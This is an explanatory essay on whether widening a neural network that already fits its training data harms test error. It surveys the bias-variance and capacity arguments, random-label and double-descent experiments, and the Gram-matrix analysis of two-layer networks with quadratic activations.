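# Does extra width harm a network that already fits its training data? The evidence from quadratic activations

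## What does it mean to interpolate the training data, and why was extra width expected to hurt?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs agree with a set of known examples, in the hope that the outputs will also be right on new inputs. A larger network has more weights and can fit more examples. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers long expected that a network large enough to reproduce every example exactly would fit the noise in the data as well as the pattern, and so would predict badly on new inputs. In experiments, however, such networks have often predicted well. Some of the clearest proofs on the question concern a very small kind of network whose hidden units square their input.

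### The network and its errors

A two-layer network takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers (the brightness of d pixels, say). It has m hidden units. Unit j has its own list of d weights, w_j. It multiplies each input coordinate by the matching weight, adds up the products to get a single number w_j·x, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation, to that number. The network's output is a weighted sum over the units:

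f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x)

The width, m, is the number of hidden units. A common activation is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With the quadratic activation, σ(z) = z², and every output weight a_j fixed at 1, the formula becomes the sum of the squares (w_j·x)². *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik, 2019) analyses this model.

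A network's parameters are the numbers that training can change. A quadratic network with d inputs, m hidden units and output weights fixed at 1 has md parameters. A standard network also trains its output weights and a constant added at each hidden unit and at the output, so it has (d + 1)m + (m + 1). For 784-pixel images and 100 hidden units, that is 78,601 parameters, and each further hidden unit adds 786.

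The training data consist of n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n), where y_i is the label of input x_i. The training error of a network f is the average of (y_i − f(x_i))² over these examples. The test error is the expected squared error on a fresh input from the same distribution as the training inputs, and a network generalises when its test error is low. A network interpolates, and is called an interpolator, when it reproduces every training label exactly, so that its training error is zero. This definition concerns only the network's outputs at the training inputs and does not specify its outputs anywhere else.

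With real data nobody knows the true function, so theorists often make their own. They fix one network, the teacher, of width m*, feed it random inputs and record its outputs as labels. They then train a second network, the student, of width m, on those input-label pairs alone. Because the true function is known, they can calculate the student's test error. Whenever m is at least m*, a student with zero training error and zero test error exists, since one can copy the teacher into m* of the hidden units and set all the weights of the remaining units to zero. Training may find this student or some other interpolator. Some set-ups also add label noise, random error in the training labels that carries no information about new inputs.

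### Bias and variance

The older expectation rests on two arguments. The more familiar one goes back, for neural networks, to Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Suppose the labels equal some true function g(x) plus noise. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and training afresh on each, so that every set yields its own f. Fix one input x, and let f̄(x) be the average prediction there over all the training sets. Then

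average of (f(x) − g(x))² = (f̄(x) − g(x))² + average of (f(x) − f̄(x))²

This follows from adding and subtracting f̄(x) inside the square on the left and expanding, because the cross term averages to zero. The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging the predictions over training sets. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction varies from one training set to another.

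The identity always holds, but the trade-off is the further claim that whatever lowers one term tends to raise the other. Geman and colleagues illustrated it with two extremes. A function chosen without looking at the data has no variance but probably a large bias. A function that passes through every noisy label has no bias at the training inputs, but its variance there equals the variance of the noise. They then applied the same reasoning to width. A network with one hidden unit can express little, so its bias is large. With enough hidden units, the network interpolates the data, and the concern becomes high variance. In their words, "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance", though they noted that stopping training before it converges might soften the effect.

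If bias falls and variance rises as a model grows, their sum should fall and then rise, which gives a U-shaped curve of test error against complexity (Neal, 2019, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*). In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) cite the textbook corollary that a model with zero training error has overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly".

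Polynomial fitting illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the inputs are x = 0, 1, 2, …, 10, and each label is the height of a straight line at that point plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. A straight line fitted by least squares gives a prediction at x = 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.52 around the truth. A polynomial of degree ten has eleven coefficients, so exactly one such polynomial passes through all eleven points. Its prediction at x = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 9.7. Neither method is biased, since both can represent the true line, so the whole difference is variance. The high-degree polynomial has to bend to meet each noisy label, and it swings widely near the ends of the range.

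This intuition formed in classical statistics, much of which, as Curth (2024) observes in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, measured error at the training inputs themselves, with freshly drawn noise in the labels. Every interpolator has the same expected error by that measure. Its prediction at x_i is the true value g(x_i) plus the old noise, the new label is g(x_i) plus new noise, and the expected squared difference is twice the noise variance. Widening a network that already interpolates therefore cannot change this error, and any harm or benefit has to appear at new inputs. There, even the claim that more flexibility lowers bias may not hold. Copying the label of the nearest training point is the most flexible nearest-neighbour method and has no bias at the training inputs, but the point nearest to a new input may lie some distance away and have quite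 a different true value. Averaging over a few neighbours can then lower both bias and variance.

### Capacity

The other argument is about how rich a class of functions a network can compute as its weights vary. For yes-or-no classifiers, the usual measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines that split a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side have VC dimension 3, because they can produce all eight labellings of three points at the corners of a triangle, but no set of four points allows all sixteen. For networks with real-valued outputs, the analogous measure is the pseudodimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the outputs can fall above or below chosen thresholds in every possible pattern.

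Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that if a class of functions has finite capacity, then given enough examples, with high probability every function in the class has a training error close to its error on new data. This includes the function that training returns, however training arrived at it. Classes with lower capacity need fewer examples for this to hold.

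Capacity grows with the size of a network. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, studied networks whose units output only +1 or −1. They showed that with W weights and N units the VC dimension is at most 2W log₂(eN), where e is about 2.718. For one hidden layer they also gave a lower bound of roughly the number of hidden units times the number of inputs, which is close to W for large networks. Dropping constants and logarithms, they suggested as a rule of thumb that the number of examples should be about the number of weights divided by the error rate one will tolerate. For 90% accuracy that means ten examples per weight, so the network with 78,601 parameters would need some 786,000 examples, and every extra hidden unit would add nearly 8,000 more. For ReLU networks with W weights in L layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension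 and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved an upper bound on the VC dimension of order WL log W and found networks that nearly reach it.

The argument that widening a network on fixed data can only make matters worse has two weaknesses. First, low capacity is needed for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution of data, but Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a class without this guarantee may still do well on particular distributions. Baum and Haussler's lower bound on the number of examples likewise shows only that the learner will fail on some distribution. Second, the number of parameters is not the same as capacity. The curves sin(αx) have a single parameter α but an infinite VC dimension. Capacity can also be lower than the parameter count suggests. In quadratic networks, for example, units beyond a certain width add parameters but no new functions.

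Interpolating noisy labels raises a separate difficulty. The training error is zero, but the error on fresh noisy labels cannot fall below the noise level. This gap remains however much data one collects, so an argument that relies on showing the two errors are close fails even if the network predicts about as well as possible.

### Which interpolator?

Suppose the labels at the same eleven points had no noise and lay exactly on a line, and we fit them with polynomials of degree up to eleven. The product x(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 10) is zero at every training input, so adding any multiple c of it to the line leaves the training error at zero. At x = 0.5, though, the product is about 320,000, so even c = 0.001 puts the prediction off by 320. The class therefore contains both the perfect answer and arbitrarily bad ones, all with zero training error.

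In this example, not every interpolator generalises. Whether the one that training finds generalises depends on the training procedure. If the procedure picks the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, it will return a curve almost indistinguishable from the line. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses a penalty that grows with the power of x to make the general point that the polynomial can have any degree, provided something steers the fit towards the low powers. Asking whether a typical interpolator generalises has no meaning until someone specifies how to draw one. If c is drawn at random from anything like an ordinary range, nearly every draw generalises terribly.

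Researchers have asked different questions about networks that fit their training data, and people often confuse these questions. Belkin and colleagues suggest that common training algorithms favour interpolators with small norm, meaning roughly small weights, which is a claim about the network that training finds. Emschwiller, Gamarnik and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks and Polynomial Regression*, argue against explanations of that kind and ask when every student network that fits the teacher's labels must generalise, however wide it is. Wilson's argument is about the typical network that fits the data, because the weight settings that generalise may take up far more volume than those that fit but do not generalise. A crude way to test this is "guess and check", which means drawing weights at random until some setting fits the data.

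If every interpolator generalizes well, then so do the typical interpolator and the one that training finds. If some generalize poorly, the other two questions remain open, since the bad interpolators might be rare or training might avoid them. Even if the typical interpolator generalizes well, training may find an untypical one that does not. The later sections answer the three questions separately because, for quadratic networks, the number of examples needed to guarantee good generalization differs between them.

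### Two senses of "overparametrised"

"Overparametrised" has two meanings in this debate. Emschwiller and colleagues open with the common one, that a network has more parameters than there are training examples. In the teacher-student setting, it often means that the student has more hidden units than the function being learned requires (m > m*).

"Overparameterized" can mean having more parameters than training examples or having more hidden units than needed to match the teacher, and neither implies the other. Take quadratic networks with unit output weights, inputs of 100 numbers, and 2,000 examples. A student of width 10 learning from a teacher of width 5 has twice the units it needs but only 1,000 parameters, half the number of examples. A student of width 50 learning from a teacher of width 50 has 5,000 parameters but no more units than it needs. *Optimization and Generalization of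 Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* (Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová, 2020) uses the term only for widths above the input dimension d. For quadratic networks this is a version of the second meaning, because d hidden units are enough to match a teacher of any width.

The question is how test error changes as the width m increases, with the training data fixed and training error held at zero. Fixing the data rules out improvement from seeing more examples. Requiring zero training error excludes the gains a small network makes by becoming wide enough to fit the data.

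A network of width m + 1 can reproduce any network of width m by switching off one unit, so widening never removes an interpolator and may add new ones. As width grows, the largest test error among the interpolators can therefore only stay the same or rise, and the smallest can only stay the same or fall. The test error of the network that training returns can go in either direction. To prove that extra width is harmless for every interpolator, one has to show that, at any width, none of the interpolators it adds has a larger test error than the worst narrower one.

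## What happens in practice when a network that already fits its data is made wider?

Researchers have tested the effect of width directly many times since 2014 by training wider and wider networks on the same examples, continuing after the training error reaches zero. The test error usually keeps falling. In some experiments it first rises to a peak around the width at which the network can only just fit the data, and in a few it is high again at very large widths.

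Most of these experiments concern image classification, where "zero training error" can mean just that every training image is classified correctly. A classifier with ten possible answers outputs ten scores and picks the largest, so it can be right on every image without matching its target numbers exactly. This takes far fewer weights than an exact match. Researchers use "interpolate" for both, which makes some experiments seem to disagree more than they do.

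### The first width sweeps

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They shrank the images to 100 pixels, used 50,000 training images from MNIST and 40,000 from CIFAR-10, and applied no weight decay or other penalty. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as width increased further. It did not rise even after the weights outnumbered the training images, which happens at about 455 hidden units because each unit has 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights.

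A wider network can represent more functions, and the improvement might have come from that. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a tiny network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and replaced every label in the dataset with that network's answer, so that any network at least as wide could represent the labels perfectly. With 2,000 training images and results averaged over five runs, test error still fell as they widened networks that already had zero training error. It fell even after they randomised 5% of the labels, where one would expect the extra capacity to go into fitting noise. In a separate comparison on 2,000 images with their original labels, weight decay tuned on validation images lowered test error slightly but didn't change the trend.

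To explain this, they proposed that training tends towards solutions of low complexity, perhaps those with small weights, and that a wide network may contain simpler solutions than a narrow one. They also asserted that the vast majority of the zero-error weight settings in a large network "would horribly overfit", but did not sample such settings to check. Wilson holds nearly the opposite view and cites "guess and check" experiments whose networks generalised competitively with trained ones.

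### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, varied the labels instead of the width. They replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained several kinds of network again with the same settings. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so no method can do better on new images than the 10% accuracy of guessing. The networks still fitted the random labels. The figures below are for training without weight decay or data augmentation (adding shifted or cropped copies of the images), and all four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

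| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

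Zhang and colleagues trained a larger Inception network on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 categories. It reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, without any adjustment to its settings for the task. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

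These results are a serious problem for the capacity argument. A class of functions that can fit random labels is about as rich as a class can be, so a bound that depends on richness alone guarantees nothing. Counting only the functions that training can reach does not avoid the problem. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, that set cannot be small, because training fit the random labels.

The experiments also show that, for these networks, not every interpolator generalises. Zhang and colleagues randomised varying fractions of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly every time, but test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing as they randomised more labels. A network trained on mostly random labels still fits all the images that happened to keep their correct labels. The same network trained on the true labels fits those images too, but it predicts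 well on new images, while the first is close to useless. So fitting the data does not guarantee that such networks generalise at this sample size, and any explanation has to depend on which interpolator training finds, or which ones are common.

Explicit regularisation does not seem to explain why these networks generalise well. The small Inception network reached 85.75% test accuracy without random cropping or weight decay, 86.03% with weight decay alone, and 89.05% with both, so almost all of the gain came from cropping.

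### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues proposed that the textbook U-shaped curve and the new results are parts of a single curve, which they named double descent. As a model grows, test error falls, rises to a peak where the model is just large enough to fit the data, and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum.

For two-layer networks, Belkin and colleagues' main evidence came from 4,000 MNIST images. They trained on squared error, with each label written as ten numbers (a 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others), so an exact fit means matching 40,000 numbers. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, which is roughly 50 hidden units. Neyshabur and colleagues had seen no such peak, and their 32-unit network classified 50,000 images correctly with only 3,520 weights. The two results are compatible because correct classification only requires the right digit to get the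 largest score, which is much easier than matching every number. Belkin and colleagues add that the peak is narrow, so an experiment with widely spaced widths can miss it, and that stopping training early hides it.

They also studied a simpler model, in which the hidden weights stay at random values and only the output weights change. When several settings of the output weights fit exactly, they chose the one with the smallest sum of squares. With 10,000 MNIST images, test error peaked at 10,000 hidden units, where the fitted model had no predictive ability. Beyond that width the error dropped sharply, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many units. The norm of the solution peaked and fell along with the error. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, the (rescaled) norm of the output weights was about 695 with 40 random ReLU units and about 159 with 4,000. More units give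 the fitting procedure more exact fits to choose from, including smoother ones.

The peak had been reported before this work introduced the name. Wilson traces it back at least to Opper and colleagues in 1989, with several more reports in the early 1990s.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues then looked for the effect in networks closer to those in everyday use, in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They varied the width of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, from very narrow up to its usual size, and trained each version for 4,000 passes through the data. They also varied the width of five-layer convolutional networks and translation transformers. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the ResNet's test error levelled off around the interpolation point and then kept falling as width increased. When they corrupted some of the labels, the plateau became a peak. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes,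 the error peaked even without added label noise.

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that at the peak effectively only one network fits the training data, and making it fit even slightly wrong labels ruins its predictions on other inputs. A wider network has many exact fits, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels with less harm to its other predictions. They see label noise mainly as a way of making the task harder for the model, which would explain why a hard task such as CIFAR-100 shows a peak even without label noise.

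"Deep Double Descent" also replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches close to zero training error. This number grows with training time, so a single wide network can pass through the peak in test error as it trains. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, the test error of a wide ResNet fell, rose and fell again. Adding data can also bring a network close to the peak, so more data can hurt. A transformer of suitable size translated worse after training to completion on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000, because the larger set put it near its peak. Stopping training at the best moment removed the peak in most cases, but not for ResNets on CIFAR-100.

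Later experiments examined the role of label noise. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), the test error of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 did not rise and then fall again during training, at any width, when fewer than about 2.5% of the labels were wrong. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), the test error of a two-layer network trained on 4,000 MNIST images fell steadily with width when the labels were clean, but had a distinct peak when 10% or 20% were wrong. Belkin and colleagues had found a peak with the same number of MNIST images and no added noise, so the details of training must matter too.

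### Does the peak depend on how one counts?

Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent in decision trees, which sort inputs into groups, or leaves, and predict the average label in each. They enlarged a single tree until it fitted the data. A tree with one example per leaf cannot grow further, so they then added parameters by averaging more and more trees. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that the horizontal axis therefore switches from tree size to number of trees exactly at the peak. When they varied one quantity at a time, test error followed an ordinary U or L shape as the trees grew, and kept falling as they added trees. They could move or remove the peak by switching earlier from growing trees to averaging more of them.

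Curth and colleagues show that adding units to the random-unit model can change two things: the number of coefficients that the data determine and the quality of the features. Once there are more units than the n examples, the smallest-norm exact fit is the same as an ordinary least-squares fit on just n features, each a combination of all the random units. Past the peak, then, the data still determine n coefficients, and further units only improve the n features.

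In all these methods a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. They then propose counting effective parameters by summing the squared weights, averaging over the test inputs and multiplying by n, the number of training examples. Copying the nearest neighbour's label puts a weight of 1 on one example, which gives n effective parameters, while averaging the nearest five puts 1/5 on each, which gives n/5. By this count the wider interpolating models are less complex than the narrower ones, and test error is again U-shaped when plotted against the number of effective parameters.

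I think the criticism succeeds against the claim that double descent overturns the U-shaped curve in these methods, but it has much less bearing on the question about width. An engineer sets the number of hidden units, and setting it higher lowered the error, however the axis is labelled. The recount shows how the wide models differ, which is that they spread each prediction over more training labels. Curth and colleagues also say that they leave out deep networks. The two-layer sweep on MNIST does change procedure at the threshold. Below it, Belkin and colleagues started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, and above it they started from random weights. When they repeated the sweep with random starts throughout, the results were noisier but the double descent was still visible.

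Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, work out how test error in the random-unit model relates to the size of the weights instead of the width. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has little practical relevance, because it depends on measuring model size by the number of parameters and is not expected with early stopping. It also acknowledges that research on double descent has led to useful methods.

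Wilson's objection is that there was never much of a mystery. Older theory can handle huge models so long as it asks how simple the chosen function is and ignores how many others were available. Suppose the trained network can be stored, given its architecture, in a file of C bits. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where error means the fraction of wrong answers. Width does not appear in this bound. Some arithmetic shows what it demands. With 50,000 training images, zero training error and δ = 0.05, the guarantee drops below 50% error only if the file is smaller than about 4.5 kilobytes. A network that has fitted 50,000 random labels with ten classes must contain those labels, which take about 21 kilobytes, and the bound then exceeds 100%. So it separates true labels from random ones, as capacity bounds cannot. It is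 also attainable: Wilson cites a bound of this family that guarantees at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are unpersuaded by explanations of this sort, because a function with a short description under one coding scheme can have a long one under another. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that any predictor can be seen as having some simplicity bias, so identifying the bias "can only be a starting point". Wilson's inequality is a theorem and holds for any coding scheme fixed in advance. But it takes the network's small compressed size as given, so it doesn't explain why training should produce compressible networks on real data, or why wider networks should compress better, as Wilson reports they do. Wilson calls the second question open.

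### Where networks still interpolate

Large language models mostly do not fit their training data perfectly. Wilson notes that many of them are not overparametrised, meaning that they do not have more parameters than training examples. Language models are also trained to predict the next word of a text, and the same opening words continue differently in different documents, so no single function can predict every continuation with certainty. A model may memorise particular passages, but it cannot reduce the error on its whole training corpus to zero. In pretraining, a wider model also fits the training data better, so these models provide little evidence about what width does once the fit is perfect.

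Fine-tuning continues training a large model on a comparatively small set of examples, so the parameters can easily outnumber the examples. But I would be wary of applying the results of these width experiments to fine-tuning, because the experiments did not start from a pretrained model, whose weights already contain most of what the fine-tuned model will have learned.

For image classification, the effect of extra width depends on the size of the dataset. Belkin and colleagues estimated that interpolating ImageNet exactly might take around a billion parameters, more than many networks of the time had, and concluded that the classical U-shaped curve was the better guide there. The random-label result suggests that much smaller networks come close to classifying every training image correctly, which is a looser standard. Practitioners also commonly use early stopping to prevent interpolation.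 OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work by Nakkiran and colleagues, describes double descent as appearing without early stopping or regularisation.

In 2026, interpolation remains routine mainly on small research datasets. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reproduces the training-time version of double descent with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, without weight decay and with up to 20% of the labels wrong. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reports a new width sweep of two-layer ReLU networks trained on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and all 60,000 MNIST training images. Ten or fewer hidden units were enough to fit each set, and beyond that width the test error fell steadily. It showed no peak, as expected if the sweep began beyond it.

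### When more width hurts

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that with enough label noise relative to the number of examples, test loss rises again after the second descent as the network gets wider, so an intermediate width is best. They call this rise the final ascent. Stronger weight decay made it worse, as did training methods designed to cope with wrong labels. Neyshabur and colleagues had seen test error fall steadily with width when 5% of the labels were wrong, and they found a small benefit from weight decay on the original labels. The effects of both width and regularisation may therefore depend on the amount of label noise.

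Test error can also depend on the training procedure at a fixed width. In *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026), two-layer networks with 4,000 to 8,000 hidden units reached zero training error on a subset of MNIST but still had very large test errors. Retraining a network of 5,000 units with a learning rate of 0.01 for 4,000 passes lowered the test error and restored the second descent.

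*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) with some of the answers wrong. Double descent appeared with every activation tried, but with quadratic units, which the following sections analyse, test accuracy levelled off as the width grew towards 10,000.

Besides predicting that test error can fall with width, a theory therefore has to allow networks of the same architecture to fit the same data and yet generalize well or badly. It also has to predict how much label noise, and what kind of training or weight decay, makes extra units harmful rather than helpful.

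## Why does a quadratic network come down to a single matrix?

Two quadratic networks can have different weights, and even different widths, and still compute the same function. Each network's function is determined by a single matrix built from its weights, so two networks compute the same function exactly when their matrices are equal. Writing the network in terms of this matrix shows that extra width adds no new functions once there are as many hidden units as input coordinates.

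### From the weights to S

Take the network f(x) = (w₁·x)² + … + (w_m·x)², with every output weight fixed at 1. Put the weights in a matrix W with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input coordinate, so that W has m rows and d columns. Then Wx is the list of the m numbers w_j·x, and the output is the sum of their squares, ‖Wx‖². If x stands for a column of numbers and xᵀ for the same numbers in a row, then

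f(x) = ‖Wx‖² = (Wx)ᵀ(Wx) = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀSx, where S = WᵀW

S is the Gram matrix of the weights, and it is d × d at any width. Its entry S_ab is the sum over units of each unit's weight on coordinate a times its weight on coordinate b. The network's output is the sum of S_ab x_a x_b over all a and b.

With two input coordinates, for example, hidden units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) give (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂². Units with weights (√2, 0) and (0, √2) also give 2x₁² + 2x₂². Both networks have the same S, with 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

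The network's output is linear in S, so each training example puts one linear equation on the entries of S. As Sarao Mannelli and colleagues point out, this makes the training error a convex function of S, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The output is not linear in W, since doubling every weight quadruples it, and the training error is not convex in W. The weights W and −W compute the same function, so if one fits the data the other does too, but halfway between them all the weights are zero and so is the output, which generally doesn't fit the data.

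The matrix S is always positive semidefinite, meaning that it is symmetric and xᵀSx is never negative, because xᵀSx is a sum of squares. A symmetric d-by-d matrix has d perpendicular directions along which it just multiplies vectors by a number, and these numbers are its eigenvalues. The matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when none of them is negative. Its rank is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, and S has rank at most m because it is a sum of m matrices w_jw_jᵀ, each of rank at most one.

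Conversely, every positive semidefinite matrix of rank at most m is the matrix S of some network of width m. This network has one hidden unit for each non-zero eigenvalue λ, with weights √λ v, where v is the corresponding unit eigenvector. Any remaining units have zero weights.

Many different weight matrices W give the same S. Suppose we multiply W on the left by an m-by-m matrix Q that rotates or reflects, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix I. The hidden units of QW are mixtures of the old ones, but (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW, so S stays the same. Conversely, Gamarnik and colleagues use a standard result of linear algebra that two weight matrices of the same width with the same S always differ by such a Q. However much data a student gets from a quadratic teacher, it can therefore recover at most S*, not the teacher's individual hidden units.

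### What width does

In *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026) describe width as a constraint on the rank of S. A d-by-d matrix cannot have rank above d, so the constraint matters only while m is less than d. Once m reaches d, the network can produce every positive semidefinite matrix, and further hidden units add weights without expanding the set of functions it can represent. For inputs of 100 numbers, this happens at 100 hidden units.

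| Width m | Weights in W | Highest possible rank of S | Free numbers in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 955 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 3,775 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 5,050 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 5,050 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 5,050 |

The 5,050 is the 100 entries on the diagonal plus the 4,950 above it; symmetry fixes the rest. In general the count is d(d + 1)/2. When the width m is less than d, the count is the md weights minus the m(m − 1)/2 independent ways of rotating the hidden units, which change W but not S.

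Suppose there are 6,000 training examples. A network with 10,000 hidden units has more than 160 weights per example, so it is hugely overparametrised by weight count. But its output depends on only 5,050 unknowns, fewer than the number of examples. By contrast, for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the rank constraint disappears at 784 hidden units, and S then has 307,720 free entries, about five times the number of training images.

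On fixed training data, networks of width 100 and width 10,000 have the same set of interpolating functions, and therefore the same best and worst test errors within that set. If widening beyond d changes the test error, the cause must be the training procedure, which may find a different function in the set. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. They derived an equation for how S changes when the steps are very small, and it does not involve the individual weights. Networks that start from the same S therefore follow the same path, so width can affect the outcome only through the starting matrix.

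Some papers divide the output by m or √m to keep it at a convenient size as the network grows. This rescales S but does not change the argument.

Below width d, the rank constraint also makes the mathematics harder. The average of two matrices of rank 50 can have rank 100, so the matrices a network of width 50 can represent do not form a convex set, and the training problem is not convex even when written in terms of S. This is one reason many of the exact results assume m ≥ d.

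### The test error

Let S* be the teacher's matrix and let A = S* − S. On a new input x, the teacher's output minus the student's is xᵀAx, so the test error is the average of (xᵀAx)². When the coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians (mean 0, variance 1), a short calculation gives this average exactly.

Turn the coordinate axes so that they line up with the directions belonging to A's eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. A cloud of standard Gaussian inputs looks the same from every angle, so the new coordinates z₁, …, z_d are again independent standard Gaussians, and

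xᵀAx = λ₁z₁² + … + λ_dz_d²

Each z_i² has mean 1 and variance 2. The mean of the sum is therefore λ₁ + … + λ_d, which equals the trace of A, tr A (the sum of its diagonal entries). The variance is 2(λ₁² + … + λ_d²), which equals 2 tr(A²). The average of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

test error = (tr A)² + 2 tr(A²)

Gamarnik and colleagues prove this formula, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues use half of it because they define the error with an extra factor of ½. Since A is symmetric, tr(A²) is the sum of the squares of all its entries, so the test error is zero only when S equals S*. The trace term makes the test error larger when mistakes have the same sign than when they cancel. If A has 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the test error is 4 + 4 = 8. With 1 and −1 on the diagonal, it is 0 + 4 = 4.

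We can also use the formula to see how too little width affects test error. Suppose S* has full rank and its smallest eigenvalue is λ. A student with fewer than d hidden units cannot match S*, and Gamarnik and colleagues show that its test error for Gaussian inputs is at least 2λ². A student with d − 1 units can come close to this bound. If it copies S* except for the direction belonging to λ, then A has the single non-zero eigenvalue λ, and the test error is λ² + 2λ² = 3λ². So a student with d − 1 units can still have a small test error when λ is small.

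For other inputs, assume that the coordinates are independent with mean zero, and write μ₂ for the average of the square of a coordinate and μ₄ for the average of its fourth power. Expanding (xᵀAx)² produces products of four coordinates. The average of such a product vanishes unless each coordinate in it appears an even number of times, which leaves fourth powers and products of two different squares. Collecting them gives the general formula of Gamarnik and colleagues:

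test error = μ₂²(tr A)² + 2μ₂² tr(A²) + (μ₄ − 3μ₂²)(A₁₁² + … + A_dd²)

Standard Gaussians have μ₂ = 1 and μ₄ = 3, so the last term disappears.

The last term matters for some inputs. Suppose every coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so that μ₂ = μ₄ = 1. A teacher that computes 2x₁² + x₂² and a student that computes x₁² + 2x₂² have different matrices, but both always output 3, so the test error is zero and the two can't be told apart from training data either. Gamarnik and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the inputs have a continuous distribution, which ensures that zero test error means S = S*.

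### Signed output weights and centred activations

Fixing the output weights at 1 gives the same set of functions as allowing any positive output weights. A unit with output weight a > 0 and hidden weights w computes the same thing as a unit with output weight 1 and hidden weights √a·w. If output weights can also be negative, the matrix becomes S = a₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + a_mw_mw_mᵀ, which can have negative eigenvalues, and with enough units it can be any symmetric matrix.

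The number of units needed to produce any symmetric d × d matrix A depends on whether training can change the output weights. If it can, d units suffice, as Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018) note in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, because each eigenvalue of A can have its own unit, with an output weight of the same sign. If the signs of the output weights are fixed, the network needs more units, because A might have d positive eigenvalues or d negative ones. Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, therefore assume at least d positive and d negative output weights, which requires a width of at least 2d. Either way, the set of functions the network can represent stops growing at a finite width. The test error formula still holds, since its derivation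 used only the symmetry of A.

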